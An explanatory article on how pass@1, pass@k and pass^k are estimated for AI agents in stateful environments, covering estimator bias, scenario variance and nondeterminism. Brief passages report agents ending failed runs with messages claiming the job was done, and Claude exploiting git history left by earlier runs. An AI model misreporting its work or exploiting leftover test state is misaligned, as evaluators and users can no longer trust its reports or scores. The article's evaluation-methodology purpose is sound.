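# Pass@k and repeated-run metrics for AI agents that act in stateful environments

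## What is being measured when an agent is run several times?

Repeated-run metrics summarise how an AI agent performs when evaluators give it the same job several times. The common ones are pass@1, pass@k and pass^k (the last two read "pass at k" and "pass hat k"). Evaluators need them because an agent can get a job right on one run and wrong on the next, even from the same starting point. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a model can write many candidate programs and automatic tests pick out one that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the newer pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where a company needs the same request to be handled correctly every time.

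An *agent* is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Evaluators score the two together, as Anthropic's practical guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 420 office jobs, running each model in five different pieces of such software. A model's best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 percentage points, and in one case by 15.4. A score on this kind of work therefore describes the combination, and quoting it for the model alone is a little misleading.

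### A refund, and the words for describing it

Suppose a customer has received an order from an online shop containing a kettle, a lamp and a clock, and asks for a refund on the kettle. An agent handles the request and can look up customers and orders, issue refunds and send replies. It succeeds if, when it stops, the only change to the shop's database is a refund for the kettle, for the right amount and to the right card.

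That request, together with its starting database and success criterion, is a *scenario*, which many papers call a "task". A *run* is one complete attempt at the scenario, from the customer's first message until the agent stops. Many papers call this a "trial" or an "attempt". The *state* is everything in the environment that affects what happens next. Here that is mostly rows in the database, but it also includes files, running services and the clock, since a shop that takes returns for thirty days should refuse the same request on day thirty-one. The *grader* is the check that determines whether a run succeeded. A *reset* returns the environment to a defined starting state before a run.

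Real benchmarks contain similar scenarios. In the retail half of τ-bench, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the shop's rules allow only the return or the exchange. A run passes if the only write to the database is the return of the bottle, from the correct order and to the correct credit card, and if the agent's messages include two sums of money that the customer wanted to know. The agent can't see the database directly, which holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders. It has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database.

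*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark of business work in which "change or refund part of an order" is one of the standard patterns. Its grader checks that the order and refund records are correct and looks for damage elsewhere, such as a change to another customer's account.

### What the agent reports and what it leaves behind

A run produces two things that an evaluator could grade. The *transcript* contains the messages, the tool calls and what the tools returned. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the kettle example, the transcript may end with a message that the refund is on its way while the refunds table is empty or holds a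 refund for the lamp.

Failed runs look finished often enough to ruin a careless evaluation. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by agents built on twelve models. In 84.86% of them, the agent ended with a closing message and no open question. In 80.88%, it had also made at least one tool call that could change the state, so a grader that checked only for these two signs would have passed those runs.

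Some clean endings are not false claims, since an agent that refuses a request also ends cleanly. *Experience Rot* (2026) comes closer to counting false claims because it sorted closing messages by their wording, looking for words such as "done" or "updated" with no mention of failure. In one setting, where the agents had complete documentation but out-of-date experience, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message reporting the job as done.

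Even a careful reader of the transcript can miss a fault. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that had to switch off a user's automatic email reply. It picked the right account and tool but supplied the setting as the text "False" instead of the Boolean value false. Software of this kind treats any non-empty text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. The tool returned no error, and the agent reported success and quoted the updated record as evidence. Only a check of the stored value, including its type, could catch the error.

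Another advantage of grading the state is that the agent can choose its own route. One run may find the order by its number and another by the customer's email address, and runs may ask for confirmation at different points. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to widen such benchmarks, accepts any sequence of actions that ends in the target state. Anthropic reports that graders that require particular tool calls in a particular order are brittle, because agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated.

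Grading by the database leaves out some of what happened in a run. In 477 of the 507 scenarios that Li and colleagues use, the grader ignores the closing message, so an agent could refund the kettle correctly, tell the customer that the shop had refused, and pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may pass in τ-bench after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy forbids. A pass-or-fail verdict also doesn't identify the step at which a run went wrong; *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) calls it "a single bit". The database is still the better evidence of whether the customer got the money, and scores in this field are mostly based on it.

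### Why an action is unlike a written answer

An agent that issues a refund changes the records it works with, so unless the evaluator resets them, the next run starts from a different state. This problem doesn't arise when a model is given the same exam question twenty times, because its answers don't change the question.

Within a run, an agent's actions change the environment its later steps work in, and it often can't undo them. Suppose the agent refunds the lamp by mistake, then looks at the order again and notices. Refunding the kettle is no longer enough to pass, because the lamp's refund is in the database and the "no other change" condition has already failed. Some systems would let the agent cancel the mistaken refund, though the cancellation may leave entries of its own. In the environment of *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, no operation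 restores an earlier state.

The effect can also carry over from one run to the next. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A successful run changes the order's status to "return requested", and if nobody resets the database, the second run starts from there. The customer makes the same request, but the agent should now explain that the return has already gone through. The grader would still compare the database with the original target, which includes the return, so an agent that changed nothing would match the target because of the previous run.

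Leftovers from earlier runs can be less obvious. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left by earlier runs. The same guide warns that stale files or exhausted memory can instead make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Careful benchmarks reset the environment between runs. Liu and colleagues build a new copy of the environment in memory for every run. Li and colleagues restore the starting database and open a separate tool session each time, because they hold that two runs must not share database rows, cached tool data or side effects. Running the same scenario again then means giving the agent the same request from the same starting state, with no trace of the previous run.

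### One scenario and its success probability

Runs differ even when the environment is reset perfectly. A language model normally generates text partly at random, and in many benchmarks a second model plays the customer, whose phrasing also varies. So the agent may refund the kettle correctly on one run and fail to on the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) starts from this observation about agents that operate a desktop computer.

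We can describe such behaviour with a *success probability*, written p, which is the chance that one run of a given agent on a given scenario succeeds. Its value depends on both the agent and the scenario. The same agent might have a p of 0.9 on the kettle and 0.5 on a request that involves two orders and a gift card, and a different agent would have different values for both.

Estimating p takes repeated runs, because a single run shows only a pass or a fail. An agent with a p of 0.99 will almost always pass a single run, but an agent with a p of 0.4 will often pass one too. If the agent refunds the kettle correctly on 14 runs out of 20, then 0.7 is a sensible estimate of p, though the true value could be higher or lower. Passing every run doesn't prove that p is 1 either. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort scenarios into those an agent solved on every run, on some runs and on none,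 which is a convenient way of presenting results. But an agent with a p of 0.8 will pass three runs out of three about half the time, so "solved on every run" can describe a scenario on which the agent fails one time in five.

What an evaluator needs to know about p depends on how the agent will be used. The simplest question is how often the agent succeeds. If the shop runs the agent once per request, the manager wants to know what share of requests it will handle correctly. That share is pass@1, the average success probability over the scenarios. Evaluators can estimate pass@1 from one run of each scenario, but several runs give a better estimate. The "1" refers to success on a single attempt, not the number of runs used for the estimate.

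A developer may instead want to know whether the agent ever succeeds. The shop might be able to let the agent try the refund on several copies of the database and keep one in which everything checks out, or the developer may just want to find out whether the agent can do the job at all. Pass@k measures this as the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, averaged over scenarios.

An evaluator may instead want to know whether the agent always succeeds. This matters to a shop that will receive essentially the same kettle request every week, with no one checking the agent's work. The matching metric is pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs succeed, again averaged over scenarios. "Ever" and "always" are loose terms, because both metrics depend on k. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, so neither means much unless the evaluator states k. At k = 1, both equal pass@1.

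Agents with almost the same pass@1 can behave very differently across repeated runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails predictably on particular scenarios can have the same average as one that fails at random. In Li and colleagues' results, over 20 runs of each of 507 scenarios, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had pass@1 of 58.31% and 57.37%. The GPT-6 Astra agent passed 231 scenarios on every run, failed 147 on every run, and had mixed results on the other 129. The Kimi-K3 agent passed only 68 on every run, failed only 31 on every run, and had mixed results on the other 408.

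A shop could plan around the first agent by finding out which requests it can handle and sending the others to a person. The second agent could succeed or fail at most requests on any given try, but it can get nearly all of them right given enough tries.

### Scenarios and runs are two different samples

Every evaluation of this kind has two sample sizes, the number of scenarios (N) and the number of runs of each scenario (n). The number of those n runs that succeed is c, so the kettle above had n = 20 and c = 14. Papers use different letters for these quantities. Rabanser and colleagues write T for scenarios and K for runs, while Li and colleagues use N for the runs of each scenario, the reverse of the usage here.

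The total number of runs is rather uninformative, because very different evaluations can have the same total. Li and colleagues made 10,140 runs per model by running each of 507 scenarios 20 times. Running the kettle scenario 10,140 times would give p for the kettle to within about a percentage point, but would provide no information about lost parcels or exchanges. Running 10,140 different scenarios once each would cover an enormous range of requests, but could not distinguish an agent like the one built on GPT-6 Astra from an agent like the one built on Kimi-K3, because a single run can't show that an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same scenario. Liu and colleagues accepted that limitation for their main results, running each of 420 scenarios once for every combination of model and software. They later added two more runs for 24 of the 124 combinations.

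N is often small because somebody has to write each scenario and verify its grader, whereas another run takes only computing time. τ-bench has 115 retail scenarios and 50 airline scenarios. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 drawn from failures they have seen.

A small N matters most when the evaluator wants to generalise to scenarios outside the set. In a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, according to a summary by the trade news site ExecutiveGov. A team with thirty refund scenarios could run each one a thousand times and know the agent's accuracy on those scenarios almost exactly, but it would still have a sample of only thirty for estimating accuracy across all similar scenarios.

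## How are pass@1, pass@k and pass^k calculated?

Evaluators calculate all three metrics from the number of runs (n) and the number of successful runs (c) for each scenario. Pass@1 is the average of c/n over the scenarios. Estimating pass@k and pass^k by raising c/n to a power gives results that are wrong on average, and differences in difficulty between scenarios introduce a separate error.

### From generated programs to customer service

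*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turns pseudocode into C++ programs. The system proposed up to 100 translations of each line, then tried combinations of them, most probable first, until a program compiled and passed a set of tests. Taking only the top translation of every line gave a correct program 25.6% of the time, and a budget of 100 tries raised that to 44.7%. The paper calls this measure "success rate at B", where B is the budget. The tries were not independent runs, because the system tried combinations in ranked order.

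Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues, called it pass@k, and applied it to programs that a model generates independently of one another. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing code, on 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests. With one program per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems. With 100, at least one program passed the tests for 70.2%. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score from choosing the best of k programs with prior knowledge of the tests. They also found that the best randomness setting depends on k. For one of their models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied programs make it more likely that at least one works. A model's best pass@1 and best pass@100 may therefore come from different settings.

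Yao and colleagues designed pass^k for tasks such as issuing refunds, where an agent can't make several attempts and keep only the correct one. Every run of a τ-bench scenario has the same customer instructions and starting database, and the database responds to a given action in the same way. Only the text that the agent and the simulated customer generate can vary, so pass^k shows whether the agent can handle the same request when the conversation goes differently.

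In the original 2024 results, the best of the twelve models was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a pass@1 of 61.2% on the retail scenarios and 35.2% on the airline ones. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Models have improved a lot since then, but they are still inconsistent. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note that even the strongest models struggle to perform consistently on Thinkingbox, a recent benchmark of business work.

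### Counting groups of runs

Suppose an agent attempts the kettle refund ten times and succeeds six times, so n = 10 and c = 6. The evaluator wants to estimate pass^3, the chance that three independent runs all succeed.

To estimate pass^3 and pass@3 from ten runs, consider all 120 possible groups of three. If six runs succeeded and four failed, all three runs succeeded in 20 of the groups, all three failed in 4, and the other 96 are mixed. The estimate of pass^3 is the share of groups in which every run succeeded, which is 20/120, or 16.7%. The estimate of pass@3 is the share with at least one success, which is 116/120, or 96.7%. Using every group is better than splitting the runs into three separate batches, because that would leave one run unused and the result would depend on which runs happened to fall together.

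Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The general formulas for one scenario are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's score is the average of these values over the scenarios. If fewer than k runs succeeded, no group consists only of successes and pass^k is 0. If fewer than k runs failed, every group contains a success and pass@k is 100%. At k = 1 each "group" is a single run, so pass^1 is c/n and pass@1 is 1 − (n − c)/n, which is also c/n. Neither formula works for k larger than n.

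With many runs, the numbers of groups become huge. Chen and colleagues made 200 runs of each problem, and C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Their code avoids computing such large numbers by multiplying fractions. We can also multiply fractions by hand, treating the runs as drawn one at a time. The chance that the first run drawn from the ten is a failure is 4/10. If it is, the chance that the second is also a failure is 3/9, and after two failures the chance for the third is 2/8. The product is 1/30, the same as 4/120.

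These estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that they would average out to the true value if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times. Chen and colleagues prove this for pass@k algebraically, but a simple argument in words covers both metrics. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then any three chosen before seeing the results, such as the second, fifth and ninth, have a p^3 chance of all succeeding. The pass^3 estimate is the share of all groups of three in which every run succeeded, so its average value is also p^3. This holds even though the groups overlap, because an average of quantities that each have mean p^3 also has mean p^3. The same argument works for pass@k, with failures in place of successes. Both arguments require the runs to be independent and share one p, so the estimates are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the evaluator forgets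 to reset the database between runs.

The 96 mixed groups count as successes under pass@3 and as failures under pass^3. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) proposes an intermediate criterion, G-Pass@k, in which the evaluator chooses what share of the k runs must succeed. If two out of three is enough, 80 of the 120 groups in the kettle example qualify (20 with three successes and 60 with two), so the score is 66.7%. G-Pass@k equals pass@k when the required share is close to zero and pass^k when it is 100%.

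The choice of threshold can change a score considerably. On a set of competition and exam math problems, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 83.6% when at least half of its 16 answers to a problem had to be right, 79.1% when at least three quarters did, and 69.5% when all 16 did. A threshold above one half is useful in math because an application could ask the question 16 times and take the majority answer. It seems less useful for refunds, where each failed run has affected someone's account.

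### Why the power formula is biased

If p were known, pass^k for one scenario would be p^k, and pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, since the agent fails on all k runs with probability (1 − p)^k. In the kettle example, using c/n in place of p overstates pass^3, giving 0.6^3 = 21.6% against 16.7% from counting groups, and understates pass@3, giving 1 − 0.4^3 = 93.6% against 96.7%.

The difference arises because the power formula can count the same run more than once. It is equivalent to drawing a run from the ten, putting it back and drawing again, so one success can fill all three places in a group. Of the 1,000 possible ordered draws, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 contain only successes, or 21.6%. If runs can't repeat, 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 of the 720 possible draws do, which is the 16.7% from before. The power formula gives the higher figure because a successful run counts as a success each time it is drawn, while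 a new run might fail.

The fraction c/n is only an estimate of p, and errors in it don't cancel when we raise it to a power. If p is 0.6, an estimate of 0.7 gives a pass^3 of 34.3%, which is 12.7 points above the true 21.6%. An estimate of 0.5 gives 12.5%, which is only 9.1 points below. Overestimates of p change the result more than underestimates of the same size, so the average comes out too high. Milletarì and Kundu give this explanation for pass^k. By the same argument, the power formula overestimates the chance that every attempt fails, so it underestimates pass@k.

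A two-run example shows the power formula's bias. If an agent has a p of 0.5, its true pass^2 is 25%. Over two runs, it succeeds on neither a quarter of the time, on exactly one half the time and on both a quarter of the time. The power formula gives 0%, 25% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. Counting groups gives 0%, 0% and 100%, for a weighted average of 25%.

Chen and colleagues found that the power formula still underestimates pass@k even when n is more than five times k. An evaluator who uses this formula can therefore raise an agent's estimated pass@k by making more runs, without changing the agent. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of how success grows with the number of attempts, also show bias in the power formula but none in the counting method.

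For a single scenario, the unbiased estimate may be no closer to the truth than the biased one, and it can vary slightly more between evaluations. Its advantage comes from averaging over scenarios, because random errors tend to cancel but a bias in the same direction does not. For example, if an agent has a p of 0.8 on every scenario and each scenario is run ten times, the power formula's average pass^8 approaches about 28.7% as scenarios are added, while the true value is 16.8%.

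### What happens when k is close to n

An unbiased estimate can still be extremely noisy. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) present *AgentWorld*, a system for testing agents on simulated customers, and illustrate pass^k with an agent that succeeds on eight of ten runs. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from ten avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They interpret this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience.

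Ten runs are too few to tell how likely the next eight are to all succeed. The 1/45 is the chance that eight of these ten runs, picked at random, include neither failure. The chance for the next eight runs depends on p, which is still very uncertain after ten runs. An agent with a p of 0.6 succeeds on exactly eight runs out of ten about 12% of the time, and an agent with a p of 0.9 does so about 19% of the time, but their true values of pass^8 are 1.7% and 43%. If p is exactly 0.8, the chance is 0.8^8 = 16.8%, but ten runs can't establish that.

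With ten runs and k = 8, the method can return only four different values, which is why it can be unbiased and still return 2.2% when the success rate is 80%. For an agent whose true p is 0.8, each value occurs this often:

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

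The average of the estimates, weighted by how often they occur, is 16.8%, which matches the true value. But most of that average comes from the one in nine or ten evaluations where every run succeeds, and the others mostly give estimates that are much too low. The *standard error*, which is how far an estimate would typically be from the true value if the evaluation were repeated, is 30 percentage points. Pass@k has the same problem when the success rate is low. An agent with two successes in ten runs gets a pass@8 of 97.8%, whereas a p of 0.2 would imply 83.2%.

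Agarwal and colleagues tested a customer-support agent on 19 combinations of a job and a customer personality, such as checking a refund for an anxious customer, with 16 runs of each. Even with 16 runs, one failure lowers the score at k = 8 from 1.00 to 0.50, and a second lowers it to 0.23. All 19 scores were one of these three numbers. An agent with a p of 0.95 would score 1.00 about 44% of the time, 0.50 about 37% and 0.23 about 15%, so a gap between two of these scores is weak evidence that one job is harder than another. Agarwal and colleagues describe the low scores as reliability gaps that a single run would hide, and some may be, but each comes from only one or two failed runs.

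More runs reduce the noise. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the standard error on one scenario. For pass^8 and a p of 0.8, it gives 21 percentage points at 16 runs and 16 points at 24 runs. Practical advice falls in the same range:

- *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of text-generating diffusion models, concludes from worst-case errors that n should be at least two to four times k.
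- Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend at least three times k. They calculated G-Pass@16 for two mathematics models with between 16 and 240 runs per question, and the scores fluctuated considerably when n was small.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also report that evaluators usually set n equal to k, to save money. Each scenario then contributes either 0 or 1 to the score, which is unbiased but as noisy as possible.

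This matters less if the evaluator wants a score only for the whole benchmark, not for each scenario. If an agent had a p of 0.8 on each of 50 scenarios, averaging would reduce the standard error at ten runs from 30 points to about four. That may be good enough for a benchmark score that describes only those 50 scenarios, but the 50 separate scores would remain nearly useless. Confidence intervals and Bayesian estimates can show this uncertainty, which a pass^k score alone does not.

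### Averaging over scenarios that differ

So far, p has mostly been the success probability for a single scenario. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard scenarios, and pass@1 is the average p across them. If p differs between scenarios and k is at least 2, pass^k is higher, and pass@k lower, than the single-scenario formulas would give for that average.

Two agents can both have a pass@1 of 50% but differ in pass@4 and pass^4. A "uniform" agent, with a success probability p of 0.5 on every scenario, has a pass@4 of 93.8% and a pass^4 of 6.3%. A "split" agent, which always succeeds on half the scenarios and never on the rest, has 50% for both because repeating a run never changes its result. Li and colleagues found a less extreme example of this difference in agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, which had almost equal pass@1 but very different patterns of repeated success.

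The general rule has a short proof. Write m for the average of p over the scenarios. For k = 2, the average of p^2 exceeds m^2 by exactly the variance of p between scenarios, which can't be negative. For any larger k, the graph of p^k curves upwards, so it never falls below a straight line that touches it. Taking the line that touches it at m, we have for every scenario

p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

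Averaging both sides over the scenarios turns the left side into pass^k and removes the last term on the right, because the differences p − m average to zero. So pass^k is at least m^k, and the two are equal only if p is the same in every scenario. The same argument applied to the failure probability, 1 − p, shows that the average chance of failing all k times is at least (1 − m)^k, so pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − m)^k.

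The evaluator must therefore calculate pass@k or pass^k for each scenario first and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu advise. Starting from the overall success rate gives a different quantity. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of reasoning models, likewise draws a benchmark's pass@k curve as the average of the curves for its separate problems. The difference can be large. Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 on three problems that Chen and colleagues print as examples. With ten tries it would almost certainly solve the easiest, would solve the middle one 84.5% of the time and would solve the hardest 4.9% of the time, for an average pass@10 of 63.1%. Putting the average of the three probabilities, 0.358, into the power formula instead gives 98.8%, because this treats every problem as if it had the average success probability.

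In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran real agents ten times each on 500 scenarios that involved fixing a reported fault in a software project. The table compares the results for two of these agents with the values the power formula would give if p were the same on every scenario.

| Agent (model and software) | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 if p were uniform | pass^5 | pass^5 if p were uniform |
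|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents are much closer to the split agent than an evaluator would guess from pass@1 alone. They solve some scenarios nearly every time and others almost never, so as k grows, their pass@k rises less and their pass^k falls less than the power formula predicts. Bjarnason and colleagues treat the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 as a sign of how much an agent's success depends on chance. By that measure, DeepSWE-preview, with a gap of 37.4 percentage points, depends on chance more than Devstral-2, with a gap of 27.1. Both gaps would be far wider if each agent had the same pass@1 but was equally likely to solve every scenario.

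In the 2024 τ-bench results, GPT-4o's score on retail scenarios fell from 61.2% for pass^1 to just under 25% for pass^8. If its success probability p had been 0.612 on every scenario, pass^8 would have been 2%. The actual figure was roughly ten times as high, which means the agent handled a sizeable group of requests correctly almost every time.

Applying the power formula to each scenario's c/n makes pass^k too high, because reusing runs biases the estimate. Applying it to the overall success rate usually makes pass^k too low, because this ignores the differences between scenarios. Both errors go in the opposite direction for pass@k. A published score that doesn't state its formula could therefore be too high or too low.

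Raising the overall success rate to a power is right for estimating the chance that an agent correctly handles a series of different users, which is close to the question Agarwal and colleagues had in mind. Eight users in a row will normally want eight different things. If their requests are drawn at random from the same mix as the benchmark and the runs are independent, the chance that the agent handles all eight correctly is pass@1 to the eighth power. For the split agent that is 0.4%, because each new user has an even chance of bringing a request that the agent always gets wrong. Its pass^8 is 50% because pass^8 measures the chance that the agent handles a single request, drawn from that mix, correctly all eight times it is repeated.

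## Why does the same agent succeed on one run and fail on the next?

Two runs usually differ even when they start from identical states, mainly because a language model picks its words partly at random. Evaluators can often turn that randomness off, but this helps less than one might expect because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from one request to the next, and tools, simulated customers and memory limits also affect what happens. Most of these differences are harmless, but some lead the agent to take a different action and reach a different result.

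### Random choice of words

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and normally draws the next token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

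exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an invented example in which an agent has received a refund request and has four possible next moves:

| Next move | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
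| Ask the customer a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent would begin by looking up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and would refuse outright in about two. (The names of real tools span several tokens, so two runs part at the first token that differs.)

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting software usually just picks the highest-scoring token every time. In principle, the model should then give the same answer to the same request.

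Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature the user supplies. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

### What still varies at temperature 0

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending an open-weight Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

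The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the hardware splits up the enormous number of additions behind each token differently depending on the batch's size. This changes token scores only slightly, but it can change which token comes top when two are almost tied, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem for evaluations that assume temperature 0 is repeatable.

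*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how rounding affects benchmark scores. The researchers ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of graphics processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point even in the 16-bit format.

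Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to parallel threads that run in varying order. Thinking Machines disagrees, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. Its researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. This is strong evidence, at least on their system, that batch size caused the differences. The fix slowed a test job from its normal 26 seconds to 42.

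### Tools, timing and simulated customers

The environment can also change between runs. A search tool may return results in a different order, or a page may load too slowly for the agent to see a button. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that varying tool results can make two runs diverge even if the model always picks the most likely token.

Evaluators can remove much of this variation by simulating the tools. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that behave deterministically, so that differences between runs come from the model. *ContractBench* (2026) combines a simulated clock with temperature 0, fixed model versions and controlled random numbers. Across 25 models, 86.6% of the 733 model-scenario pairs gave the same result on every run, usually three. The true share of deterministic pairs is probably lower, since three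 runs can match by chance. Most of the disagreement came from eight scenarios in which the result depended heavily on when the agent decided to act. Real delays are an unlikely cause because the clock was simulated, so small changes in the model's choices are a more likely explanation.

Simulated customers also add variation. *UserProxyBench* (2026) notes that the simulated user controls when the agent receives information and, in some benchmarks, also acts on the shared environment. In the kettle example, one simulated customer might give the order number in the first message, while another might say only that something arrived broken. In the second case, the agent has to ask more questions and has more chances to pick the wrong order.

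### How one early difference changes the rest of a run

Suppose the agent looks up the kettle by order number in one run and searches the customer's purchases for "kettle" in another. The lookup returns one order, but the search returns two because the customer bought another kettle last year. The model then works from different text in each run, so the probabilities of all its later tokens also differ, and in the second run it may refund the wrong kettle. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as two nested loops: each token becomes part of the text used to generate the next token, and each action produces an observation that affects the next action.

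Bjarnason and colleagues studied the process in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults introduced earlier. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They combined each model with two agent frameworks, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each of the six agents tried to fix every fault ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0.

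A round is one run of all 500 scenarios. The table gives the average score over ten rounds, with the standard deviation between rounds (in percentage points) in brackets.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
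| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. A developer who ran one round before changing this agent and one round after could see a five-point gain even if the change had no effect.

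Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. The standard deviation was the same for two agents and higher for the other four, though the increases could be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten rounds is typically off by about a quarter. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one framework and 15 in the other.

Standard deviations of one or two points in success rate can make agents look more consistent than they are, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of an agent on the same 100 tasks at temperature 0. The success rate rose from 88% to 91%, but 15 tasks changed result, nine from failure to success and six from success to failure.

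The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of groups of five runs in which some runs succeed and others fail. It was 27.1% for Devstral-2 with nano-agent and 37.4% for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym.

Runs of the same agent diverge very early. With nano-agent, the median position of the first difference between two runs of DeepSWE-preview was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, also with nano-agent, it was the 9th token at temperature 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of a run.

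Bjarnason and colleagues compare two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a feature to Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file whose location it had assumed. It had the right file but put the new code where it broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, put the code in the right place and passed.

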